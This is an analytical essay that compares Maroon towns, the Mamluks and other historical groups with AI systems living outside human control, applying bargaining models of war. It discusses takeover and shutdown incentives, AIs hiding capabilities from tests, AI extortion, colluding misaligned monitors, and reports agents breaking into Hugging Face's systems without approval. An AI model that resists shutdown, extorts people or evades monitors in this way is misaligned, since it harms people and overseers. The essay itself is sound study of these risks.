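Country Studies' *The Tigrayan Movement* lists the overthrow of the regime among the Tigrayan front's goals and also reports that the front argued for an independent federation with Eritrea. The front considered both options from early on, and becoming strong enough to win may only have decided which one it pursued. Eritrea's restraint also had limits, since it fought a border war with Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people.

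The Mamluks of Egypt never tried to leave. Rulers in the medieval Middle East bought boys, many of them Turkic, from the steppes north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them for years as soldiers. They usually freed the boys after training but expected lifelong loyalty. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied heavily on these soldiers because he distrusted his relatives. When he died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, his Mamluks helped hold the state together and defeat the invaders.

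His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began replacing his father's officers with his own men. In May 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him. Mamluk commanders soon took the sultanate, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. They kept the system of buying and training enslaved boys, which they now ran.

The Mamluks staged the coup despite years of loyal, well-rewarded service, when a new ruler threatened their position and they could defeat him. They had no hills to retreat to and little reason to leave, since they already commanded much of the army from within the capital. But soldiers like these did not always take over when they became powerful. The Ottoman Janissaries, who also began as enslaved soldiers, deposed several sultans and killed one in 1622, yet they kept the same dynasty on the throne.

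### Judging an AI that asks only for autonomy

An AI's restraint while it is weak is poor evidence of how it would behave if it became strong. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to want only autonomy or to want power over humans. If both kinds of AI would avoid attempting a takeover that was sure to fail, years of peaceful behavior leave the odds at 50–50. But if the AI passes up a real opportunity that four out of five power-seeking AIs would have taken, the chance that it wants only autonomy rises to about 83 percent. This works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real, because an AI that suspects a test has the same reason for restraint as one that is too weak to win.

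Groups that gain power do not always use it for conquest. The Americans did not try to rule Britain after independence, and the Eritreans seceded from Ethiopia rather than take it over. But these are only a few well-known cases, and circumstances favored leaving because each group had its own territory and would have found it hard to rule its former ruler. An AI might have less reason to stop at independence, particularly because its abilities could grow much faster than any human community's.

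Whether a group tries to leave or take over also depends on its position. An escaped AI in hiding, like a Maroon band, would be far from able to rule anyone. An AI to which governments had given a large role in their armies and administration would be more like the Mamluks, and might never need to escape. Its record of good service would be reassuring only if it had already had chances to take power and had not taken them.

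Even an AI with no interest in governing people could harm them by taking what they need. The United States did not want to rule Britain, but it wanted land where Native nations such as the Cherokee lived. An AI that wanted more energy, minerals or space would find people already using them, so humanity's position might be closer to the Cherokee's than to distant Britain's.

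## Why do bargains between unequal parties hold or break?

Cudjoe's people were too weak to conquer Jamaica, but the colony could not defeat them without greater losses than it was willing to accept. The peace they made in 1739 lasted 56 years. Political scientists use a simple model to explain why such unequal enemies usually do better to make a deal, and why they sometimes fight anyway.

### The bargaining range

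Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys lives and property, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the outcome beforehand, however the war ends. One side's expectation of gain can't explain a war by itself, since that side could have gained as much from a deal without the losses of fighting. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding such a deal or trusting it.

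Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as land. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take the whole prize, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the prize's value. On average, A would get p(1 − d) from war and B would get (1 − p)(1 − d). These amounts are the disagreement point, or what each side would get on average if bargaining failed. A will accept any share above p(1 − d). B will accept any deal that leaves it more than (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share must be below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range lies between these two limits on A's share.

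If A has a 0.3 chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute, A expects 0.24 of that value from war and B expects 0.56. Both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.24 and 0.44 than fight. The width of this range always equals the share that war would destroy, because the two sides save that share by not fighting.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses the same setup to show why a strong side should make concessions. If A now holds only 0.1, it would rather fight than accept that. B can satisfy A by raising A's share to 0.24, which leaves B with 0.76, well above the 0.56 it expects from war.

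Even a very weak party can get something from a bargain. If A has a 0.02 chance of winning, it would accept as little as 0.016, but B would be better off giving up as much as 0.216 than fighting. A Maroon town had little hope of beating the colony outright, but it had bargaining power because it could make the war expensive.

Some things seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a person's freedom. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war, because the two sides can usually add money to the deal or link the dispute to another issue. Cudjoe's treaty divided freedom by date. People who had already reached him could stay free, but later runaways had to go back. Powell adds that even when something really can't be divided, a lottery would be better for both sides than a war. If side A had a 0.3 chance of winning the war and side B had a 0.7 chance, a lottery could give them the same odds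 without the destruction. The difficulty is getting the loser to honor the result.

### Hidden strength and false confidence

In another of Fearon's examples, two sides dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If they have equal chances of winning, each expects $30 from war, so they can agree on any split that gives both more than $30. But if each is certain it will win, each will demand at least $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

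A smaller disagreement can have the same effect. Suppose war would again destroy a fifth of the value, and B thinks A has a 0.3 chance of winning, while A thinks it is 0.6. B will offer no more than 0.44, and A will accept no less than 0.48. When war destroys this much, the bargaining range disappears once A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's by more than 25 percentage points.

Fearon argues that two sides who could agree on the odds of a war by sharing what they know each have a reason to mislead the other. A side can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and it may fight better if it hides its plans. Before their war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia would not have believed a boast, and revealing the war plan would have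 made it less effective. A small group may even fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue, as Fearon suggests the Chechens did.

Ignorance can also make peace easier. In 1739 the colonists apparently did not know how close Cudjoe's people were to famine. Suppose he put his chances of winning at 0.1 and they put them at 0.3. He would have accepted any share above 0.08, and they would have conceded up to 0.44. If they had known about the famine and also put his chances at 0.1, they would have conceded only up to 0.28.

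### When a promise cannot last

Two sides can agree on the odds of winning and still fight if one cannot trust the other to keep a deal later. This is a commitment problem, and in these models it most often comes from a shift in power.

Suppose that A and B divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and both value the rounds equally. A war in the first round would decide who gets both pots and would destroy a fifth of each. A has only a 0.1 chance of winning now but expects to grow stronger relative to B. If B fights now, it expects 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44.

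A can try to secure peace by giving B the whole first pot. But in the second round, A can threaten war in turn. If its chance of winning has risen to q, A can expect 0.8q from fighting and will not accept less. B can therefore get at most 1 from peace in the first round and 1 − 0.8q in the second, or 2 − 0.8q in total.

| A's chance of winning in round two (q) | Most B can get from peace | What B expects from war now | Outcome |
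|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.44 | Peace is possible |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.44 | Peace is possible |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 1.44 | B is indifferent |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.44 | B attacks |

Once q exceeds 0.7, B attacks. The war wastes 0.4 of the combined pots, so A would promise B a larger share of the second pot to avoid it. But B has no reason to believe the promise, because A will be strong enough to break it.

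A longer future makes peace harder to keep, because one generous round of concessions is worth little compared with the benefits of all the later rounds. In Powell's version, the benefits continue indefinitely and both sides are very patient. With the same cost of war, a sudden rise of just over 0.25 in A's chance of winning is then enough to cause a war, so B would attack if it expected that chance to rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

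Speed also matters, because the declining side can accept a gradual change if the rising side makes concessions along the way. If there are five rounds instead of two, and A's chances rise from 0.1 to 0.9, B expects 3.6 from fighting at the start. If A's chances jump to 0.9 in the second round, B can get at most 2.12 from peace, so it attacks. If they rise by 0.2 each round, A can give up nearly everything in the early rounds, and B can get as much as 3.8 without a war.

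Powell shows that two other dangers work in much the same way. One is an advantage in striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away. The other is a concession that changes the balance of power, such as giving up high ground like the Golan Heights. The side that gives up the ground will be weaker in the next dispute and may have to concede more.

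Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter an enemy as long as it pays for a large army, but paying indefinitely may cost more than fighting one war. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### Which way power moved in Jamaica

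Between 1739 and 1795, the colony grew stronger relative to the Maroons. Roads built under the treaties made the Maroons' country easier to reach, and white superintendents took over much of their leaders' authority. The Maroon population had grown, but the towns no longer acted together, and the colony could field far more men than in the 1730s.

In the two-round example, the declining side attacks while it still can. In Jamaica that would have been the Maroons, but they did not attack. The change was slow, they kept their freedom and land throughout, and few of them could have foreseen in 1740 how much authority the superintendents would gain. The side that was growing stronger started the war of 1795. A rising power usually has little need to fight, because it can ask for better terms and expect to get them, as Jamaica's Assembly had been doing for decades.

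Governor Balcarres, however, feared that an alliance with the French would suddenly shift power toward Trelawny Town. If he thought the Maroons' chances might rise from 0.1 to 0.8, then by the logic of the two-round example, he should attack at once. His reasoning fit a commitment problem, but there was no French alliance.

That makes the war a case of bad information, though not quite the kind Fearon describes, because the Maroons were not bluffing about France. Balcarres could not simply take their word that they only wanted their grievances settled, since a town secretly working with the French would have made the same demands. But he could easily have tested their claim by granting some of those demands, as nearby planters advised. Instead, he imprisoned the leaders who came to talk. His misjudgment explains the start of the war better than the balance of power does.

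Balcarres may also have had personal reasons to prefer war. Powell shows that leaders may fight when victory would help them stay in power, even if the war leaves their state worse off. People would have blamed a governor far more for a French-backed revolt than for an unnecessary war against one town. This is a guess about his motives, but it would explain why he was more willing to fight than the planters whose estates were at risk.

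The end of the war created a commitment problem. Once the Maroons had laid down their arms on General Walpole's promise that they could stay in Jamaica, they could not punish the colony for deporting them. Gana Zumba's followers in Brazil were just as exposed after they left their hills for Cucaú. Cudjoe's people, by contrast, kept their guns and their hills in 1739, so the colony would have faced a new war if it had then cheated them. In Suriname, regular deliveries of goods eased the problem because neither side had to trust the other for long.

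The model can identify what made a war possible, but it can't prove why a particular war happened. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Another governor with the same fears might have waited a month and learned that the French were not involved.

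### Goldstein's case that humans and AIs might fight

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to a scenario in which AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He argues that there would be a significant chance of war even if both sides acted rationally, but he gives no figure.

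The restriction to roughly human-level power matters because much weaker AIs would pose little threat. Much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain, since fighting does less damage as the gap in power grows. In the model, if AIs had a 0.99 chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of the value, they would accept no less than 0.98 of the total. A bargaining range would still exist, but humans could get at most 0.02.

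Goldstein discusses three main causes of war, beginning with information failures. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into its odds of winning a war against humans. No such war has ever happened, and it might be fought over computer networks with new weapons. Biological weapons would not affect software. Even developers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and it may act very quickly and in surprising ways outside its training conditions.

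All this makes the odds hard to estimate, but two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on them. Goldstein therefore gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may assume that an AI can only be an obedient tool, and so treat human victory as certain. Both sides may also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows what AIs can do.

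After decades of fighting the Maroons, Jamaica's colonists still had to guess how many there were. AI developers have one advantage over those colonists because they can run an AI through thousands of tests before releasing it. But the tests won't help if the AI recognizes them and hides what it can do.

His second cause, probably the most serious, is power shifts. AIs tend to improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Goldstein adds that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and that AIs can increasingly help to build better AIs. Humans who expected this would be in B's position in the two-round example. They might prefer to shut the AIs down while they could, and an AI that anticipated this might act first.

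Two likely demands would make matters worse, because granting either would itself shift power. An AI might ask for the right to improve itself, and humans might insist on an off switch. An AI that accepted an off switch would trust humans with its survival, much as the people of Trelawny Town trusted Walpole's promise when they laid down their arms. Humans who allowed unlimited self-improvement would take the opposite risk. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, and the five-round example supports him, because gradual growth leaves time for concessions that a sudden jump does not.

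Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread. Even enemies often prefer a limited war, in which both spare cities or avoid certain weapons, to a total one. In his simple game, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

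Human enemies reach that level of confidence partly through what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognize without discussing them, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. Focal points work best when they protect both sides. But AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return for AIs sparing human ones, and their data centers may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating this kind of symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory of their own.

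The Maroons and the colonists had many of these symmetries. Each had families, crops and towns that the other could threaten, and their treaties could use familiar limits, such as a ban on hunting within three miles of a settlement. They also had a ceremony, the blood oath, that the Maroons thought would bind both parties.

Goldstein thinks AIs could go to war without a government, though they might build one gradually, starting with strikes and shared funds and moving on to common defense and taxes. But he thinks it perhaps most likely that humans will keep AIs within existing states without rights, a condition he compares to slavery, and that this will give the AIs a strong incentive to rebel. The result could be a civil war fought by scattered AIs using guerrilla methods. A state with weak institutions would be especially vulnerable, and if the AIs won there, they might found a state of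 their own.

This scenario comes closest to the Maroon wars, but Goldstein does not discuss one difficulty with it. Cudjoe could make peace because his followers obeyed him. The Windward Maroons had no central leader and needed a separate treaty. In Palmares, most people rejected the terms that Gana Zumba had accepted. Scattered AIs might be strong enough to disrupt a country but have no leader who could make a deal for all of them.

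### A model without bargaining

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion because it leaves out negotiation. In its model, an AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running, and humans shut it down with probability s at each step. The AI can instead seize control immediately for a one-time penalty C, after which nobody can shut it down. It values each step's reward at a fraction γ of the previous step's, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient.

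Staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)) to the AI, where γ is its discount factor and s is the chance of shutdown per step. Seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, where C is the reward the AI loses in the takeover. With γ at 0.99 and s at 1 percent, staying is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AI gains from a takeover if C is less than about 49 steps of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and s at 10 percent, C would have to be less than 4.

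Saklakov then adds humans who understand these incentives. If the AI would gain from a takeover, or lose nothing by it, the humans will shut it down first, so no peace is stable. Peace can last only if fighting would leave the AI worse off, either because its values forbid fighting or because it would lose too much.

This result depends on two simplifications. The first is that a takeover always succeeds, which was never true for Maroons. If the patient AI would be shut down after a failed attempt, it would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to prefer a takeover, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov acknowledges that controls strong enough to make a takeover likely to fail could also keep the peace.

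The second simplification is that humans cannot offer the AI anything. If they could credibly promise to reduce the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, staying would be worth about 91, and the patient AI would seize control only if it lost less than about 8 by doing so. If they promised never to shut it down, staying would be worth 100, which is more than it could get even from a takeover with no losses. A misaligned AI might therefore have good reason not to seize control. But humans would be giving up the ability to shut it down, and they could not take the promise back if the AI later became more dangerous than they expected.

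### Deals that amount to extortion

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* cites Fearon to argue that conflicting goals do not by themselves cause war. If humans and AIs can find terms that both prefer to fighting, they have reason to accept them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument for giving AIs legal rights, which they say would allow small, repeated trades that benefit both sides.

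In his reply to *Consider granting AIs freedom*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that some of these deals would be extortion. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people who were mismanaging their part of a contract. Humans could pay the AI not to start one. Both sides would prefer the payment to the pandemic, so it counts as a successful bargain in Fearon's sense.

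Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a pandemic would leave the AI 5 better off and humans 50 worse off. Any payment from humans to the AI between 5 and 50 leaves both sides better off than if the AI carried out its threat. But humans are still poorer than before the AI could threaten them. The model compares a deal only with the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal, and a threat works by making that outcome worse for the victim.

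Byrnes adds that the deal might never happen. An AI might profit from a pandemic it started secretly but not from an open threat, because the threat would expose it. If humans gave in, the same AI or another one could return five minutes later and demand far more. He also expects the terms to get worse for humans as AIs grow stronger and need people less. Humans might eventually get nothing from a deal except a painless death, which would still be slightly better than losing a war.

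Barnett replies that extortion is possible but would probably not leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thinks humans could have a comfortable retirement even in a fairly bad outcome, but acknowledges that he has not fully defended this view. He also leaves Byrnes's last point largely unanswered, since he assumes that AIs would keep sharing their wealth with people after they no longer had to.

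AIs may also be able to make more binding promises than humans can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers AIs that commit to programs others can check. Such an AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. The paper is about bargaining between AIs, but a similar ability could matter to humans. An AI that could prove it would never use its future strength against humans would solve the commitment problem in the two-round example, but one that could prove it would carry out a threat would be much more effective at extortion.

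Whether a deal is extortion depends on what each side was entitled to before bargaining began, which the model does not include. Cudjoe stopped raiding Jamaica's planters in return for land and freedom. The planters could have called this extortion, but they had no right to withhold that freedom.

The Dutch in Suriname also sent the Maroons goods in exchange for peace, and the Maroons did not use those goods to take over the colony. The Maroons numbered only a few thousand and had no prospect of suddenly becoming much stronger. An AI that doubled its strength between one delivery and the next could demand more each time.

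## How would an AI living apart from human control differ from a maroon town?

An escaped AI would grow faster than any Maroon town, because it can double as soon as it has a second set of machines to run on. By colonial counts, Jamaica's Maroon population took almost four decades after the treaties to double. But the AI would have a much worse place to hide, since those machines belong to people and stand in buildings that people can enter.

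### Computing, power and money

A Maroon town needed land, food, tools and gunpowder, whereas an AI needs computers powerful enough to run its weights, electricity to power and cool them, and money to pay for both. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, treats this running cost as the only limit on copying that comes from the technology itself, so any other limit has to come from laws and institutions. An extra copy of a leading AI model is expensive to run, while one of most other software costs almost nothing.

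*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor supplies everything and can shut the AI down. At the second, the AI earns enough to cover its own costs, but it still runs on one host, whose owner can switch it off however much money it has. At the third, it can set up copies elsewhere, so losing one machine does not end it. At the fourth, it can also revise its own methods as conditions change.

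The second level begins when expected revenue covers the cost of computing, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention one system that can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, and another that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with those costs and that income would just about break even, but the figures come from different systems, and one week's earnings don't show that an agent could keep covering its costs.

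In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long under realistic conditions. Small errors build up over long jobs, and an agent that changes its own methods may get worse at things it used to do well. They cite a 2025 test in which agents completed 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects, but agents have improved so much since then that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

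People have also built agents that fund themselves. In Spore.fun, launched in 2024, agents hold their own funds, issue digital tokens to pay for computing and create successor agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a study of the project recorded agents both surviving and dying out under market pressure. But people usually launch self-funding agents to make money for themselves, so the owner sets the goal and takes the surplus. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that an agent with its own money is still not independent if somebody else can shut down its servers.

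The most serious incident of 2026 also stopped short of independence. During a test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hyperdimensional points out that the agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. They stayed on OpenAI's machines the whole time, so somebody could have shut them down by cutting the power.

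Hyperdimensional nevertheless considers truly independent agents inevitable, partly because some well-funded people have said they intend to release them. Those statements are a good reason to expect attempts, but they don't show that the agents could pay their bills. The newsletter expects competition among agents to push the price of online piecework down to roughly what they need to keep running. It also expects many to turn to crime, which can pay better, and is unsure how many independent agents the economy could support.

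### A refuge inside human territory

Mountains made every colonial expedition against maroons expensive, but data centers have roads, power lines and staff, and turning off their electricity doesn't require an army. Maroons could also abandon a village and take their guns with them, while an AI would have to leave its machines behind and start again on others.

To stay safe, an AI would therefore depend on people not knowing where all its copies were. Hyperdimensional predicts that teams of agents spread across dozens of computing companies will be extremely hard to dismantle. Qu and colleagues describe a race in which a line of copies survives as long as new ones start faster than people remove old ones. Maroon communities faced a slower version of this race, since births and new runaways had to make up for deaths and captures.

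The disruption caused by pursuing the AI would also depend on what else people had to switch off. Stopping one rented server disrupts little, but a government might hesitate to stop a data center that also handles hospital records and bank payments, because that could do more harm than the AI had done. Another government might even shelter the AI in return for its services, as Jamaica's planters feared Spain would do for the Maroons.

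| Condition | Maroon town | AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge | Mountains, forest or swamp | Computers in human territory, perhaps in many places |
| Supplies | Its own crops, plus stolen or purchased tools and powder | Computing and electricity, which it must pay for or steal |
| Cost of pursuit | High on every expedition | Low for a known machine, high for scattered copies or shared machines |
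| New members | Births and runaways | Copies of itself |
| Speed of growth | About four decades to double | As fast as it can obtain machines |
| Dependence on the society left behind | Partial, mostly for weapons, tools and recruits | Almost total while people make the chips and run the power grid |

A Maroon town could feed itself for months without contact with a plantation, whereas an AI stops running as soon as its power fails. But a stored copy of its weights could run again years later, which makes an AI harder to shut down permanently than its dependence on electricity suggests.

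Copying could also let AIs make a single peace agreement covering all of them, which the Maroons had no way to do. Copies of one model might have goals so similar that they could bargain as one party. But they would also share flaws, so one fault could disable them all at once.

### Mohseni's model of human leverage

An AI's dependence on people might protect them, but that dependence could disappear as machines took over more kinds of work. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines what would happen then. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks whether a bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI, which is a harder test than whether they would prefer the bargain to a fight.

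In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The result depends mainly on these quantities:

- **κ (kappa), capability:** how much the AI achieves toward its own goal with each unit of resources when it is fully productive.
- **θ (theta), independence:** the fraction of that productivity the AI would keep without human help. At 0 it can do nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
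- **x̄ (x-bar):** the share humans need to keep their labor, institutions and infrastructure running. If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to the fraction θ.
- **x_h:** the share humans need to be as well off as before AI.
- **γ (gamma):** the cost humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity.
- **δ (delta):** the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans would lose if bargaining failed.
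- **α (alpha), alignment:** the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.

Humans may need only a small share of resources because AI also makes resources more useful to people. If every acre and kilowatt were five times as useful to them, they would need only a fifth of the total (x_h = 0.2).

Suppose that x_h is 0.2, x̄ is 0.1, and the AI does not care about humans at all. It can produce κθ without humans, or κ(1 − x) if it gives them a share x of at least 0.1. Sharing therefore benefits the AI only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans benefit only if x is more than 0.2, so both sides can gain only if θ is below 0.8. When θ is 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both. When θ is 0.9, the AI will give up less than 0.1, which would leave humans worse off than before AI.

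The general condition is that θ is less than 1 minus the larger of x_h and x̄. The AI's capability, κ, does not affect this condition because it multiplies what the AI can produce both with humans and without them. So a highly capable AI that needs people has more reason to pay them than a less capable AI that does not.

Humans can also get a share by threatening to do damage, which raises the most the AI will concede to 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 1, the threat is humans' only leverage, so γ must exceed 0.2. This means humans must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce if it had everything.

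Humans find it harder to protect their share through threats as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose they can destroy 10 units of its output. If it can produce 40, then γ, the fraction they can destroy, is 0.25, and they can protect their share. If it can produce 100, γ is only 0.1 and they can't, even though they can still do the same amount of damage. Mohseni does not count peace that rests only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

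Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI that could dictate terms would give them just enough to keep them working, or what they could get if talks failed, whichever was more. In the example, a share of 0.1 gives humans a welfare of about 0.39 on the model's scale, compared with 0.63 before AI. Humans can end up worse off like this even if the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's quantities. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans agreed to one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

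### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once the AI no longer needs humans or fears them, they can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. To leave them the share x_h, it must give up κx_h of its own goal in return for human welfare of about 0.63. The weight it gives to human welfare must therefore satisfy α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63). With x_h still at 0.2, the minimum rises quickly:

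| Capability (κ) | What the AI gives up (κx_h) | Minimum alignment (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.997 |

The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two sides' welfare, so the trend matters more than any single number. The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that the value of extra resources to the AI, relative to their value to humans, rises without limit as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that wanted only a fixed amount of something would not need near-perfect alignment. Among the combinations in which the AI was highly independent and humans bargained from weakness, the median alignment required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

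If there are many AIs, even sufficient care for humans might not last. Suppose that aligned AIs leave 20 percent of their resources to humans, misaligned ones leave nothing, and both grow in proportion to what they keep. The misaligned AIs will spread unless they expect to lose at least 20 percent to punishment. If monitors catch half of them and take 30 percent of their resources, the expected loss is only 15 percent. If the monitors instead take half of their resources, the expected loss is 25 percent, and misaligned AIs die out when they are rare. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, the misaligned monitors will not report other misaligned AIs. Even with the larger penalty, misaligned AIs then take over once they exceed 20 percent of the population.

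### The same leverage in Jamaica

Mohseni does not discuss Maroons, so applying the model to them is an inference. The colony, as the stronger side, takes the AI's place, and the Maroons take the humans' place. Before 1739 the colony needed nothing from the Maroons, whose leverage came almost entirely from the harm they could do. The treaties also made them useful to the colony, because they agreed to catch runaways and fight rebels, which in the model means that θ fell below 1.

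By 1795 both kinds of leverage had weakened for Trelawny Town. The colony had a much larger force than in the 1730s and four other Maroon towns to hunt runaways. Mohseni finds that a supplier has little bargaining power when the stronger side can get the same thing elsewhere. But Trelawny Town could still do a great deal of damage, so its loss of leverage explains how the colony treated the town after it laid down its arms better than it explains why the war started.

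After slavery ended, the colony no longer needed the surviving towns to catch runaways, yet the towns kept their land in practice. The model doesn't obviously explain this unless taking the land would have been more trouble than it was worth, or the authorities felt some obligation to leave it alone.

Plantation slavery is an even harsher example of people being needed but having no bargaining power. Jamaica's planters could not have grown sugar without enslaved workers, yet they took most of the value of that work by force. This is a reason to doubt that AIs would treat people well just because they needed human labor.

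### Could humans become the enclave?

Comparisons between escaped AIs and Maroons usually put humanity in the planters' place. If AIs came to run most of the economy without human help, the roles would be reversed. Humans would be the smaller community within an order run by AIs, and they would have to be useful, dangerous or easy to leave alone.

Mohseni finds little comfort in the very unequal partnerships that have lasted in nature. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a cell part descended from a separate organism, after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. Domesticated animals survive in large numbers, but people control their breeding. Humans in that position might be comfortable but would be disempowered.

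Humanity would start from a much stronger position than the Maroons did. It holds all the land, power stations and chip factories, and would have to lose them or give them up before it became an enclave. But people would not all lose leverage at the same time. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control what the AI needs. They stay better off than before AI, even if it doesn't care about them, until its independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, so to stay better off they need an alignment of 0.81 even when the AI's independence is 0.5. Cudjoe's treaty divided people in a similar way, since it protected those who could threaten the colony and did nothing for most of those still enslaved.

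### Would an AI that needs nothing from people leave them alone?

Matthew Barnett thinks it probably would. In a comment below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier for AIs but also less useful. He compares those humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone else's plans. Hardly anyone has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers now, but if they controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would.

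Barnett anticipates the reply that humans might be more like wild animals, which people often kill without meaning to when they clear a forest. He doubts that AIs would treat humans this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against the related claim that AIs far more capable than humans would ignore Earth because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines AIs that surround the Sun with energy collectors. To keep Earth lit, they would have to leave a gap and give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy they could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over.

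Trade doesn't guarantee that humans would keep their sunlight either. Comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that the stronger side may gain still more by taking the weaker side's land. To keep their sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to produce something that AIs valued more than what the AIs could make with it themselves.

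The argument depends on at least some AIs wanting as much energy as they can get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies make more money from AIs that pursue difficult goals persistently. He writes that if an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites an OpenAI model that got around a fault in a security test instead of giving up. This was evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but only weak evidence that a future AI would want all the Sun's energy. His point about the solar panel is stronger, because one AI's modest aims would not prevent a company from building a more ambitious one.

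Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's case. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed (δ would be 0 in the model). But δ can rise without a war, because AIs that outbid people for land, energy and materials would leave them with less, even if no AI regarded them as an enemy.

Mohseni also accepts that satisfying people who cared only about consumption might take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. People who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy, because correction interferes with its goals. Even an AI with limited goals would need to care about these people to some degree before it accepted correction.

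The size of the solar system matters if an AI cares about humans a little. Suppose humans need only the sunlight that reaches Earth, so x_h, the share of resources they need, is 4.5 ten-billionths. In Mohseni's formula, the alignment needed is less than 0.001 for an AI with a capability of 1 million, and about 0.88 for one with a capability of 10 billion. Needing so little therefore helps humans as long as the AI's appetite for resources doesn't grow as fast as its ability to use them, but it doesn't help if the AI places no value on humans at all.

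Barnett's argument works better against deliberate extermination than against dispossession. The Cherokee and the Saamaka lost control of land because other people wanted what was there, not because anyone needed to destroy them. An AI might eventually find plenty of energy elsewhere in the solar system, but it would start on Earth.

### Dependence and natural selection

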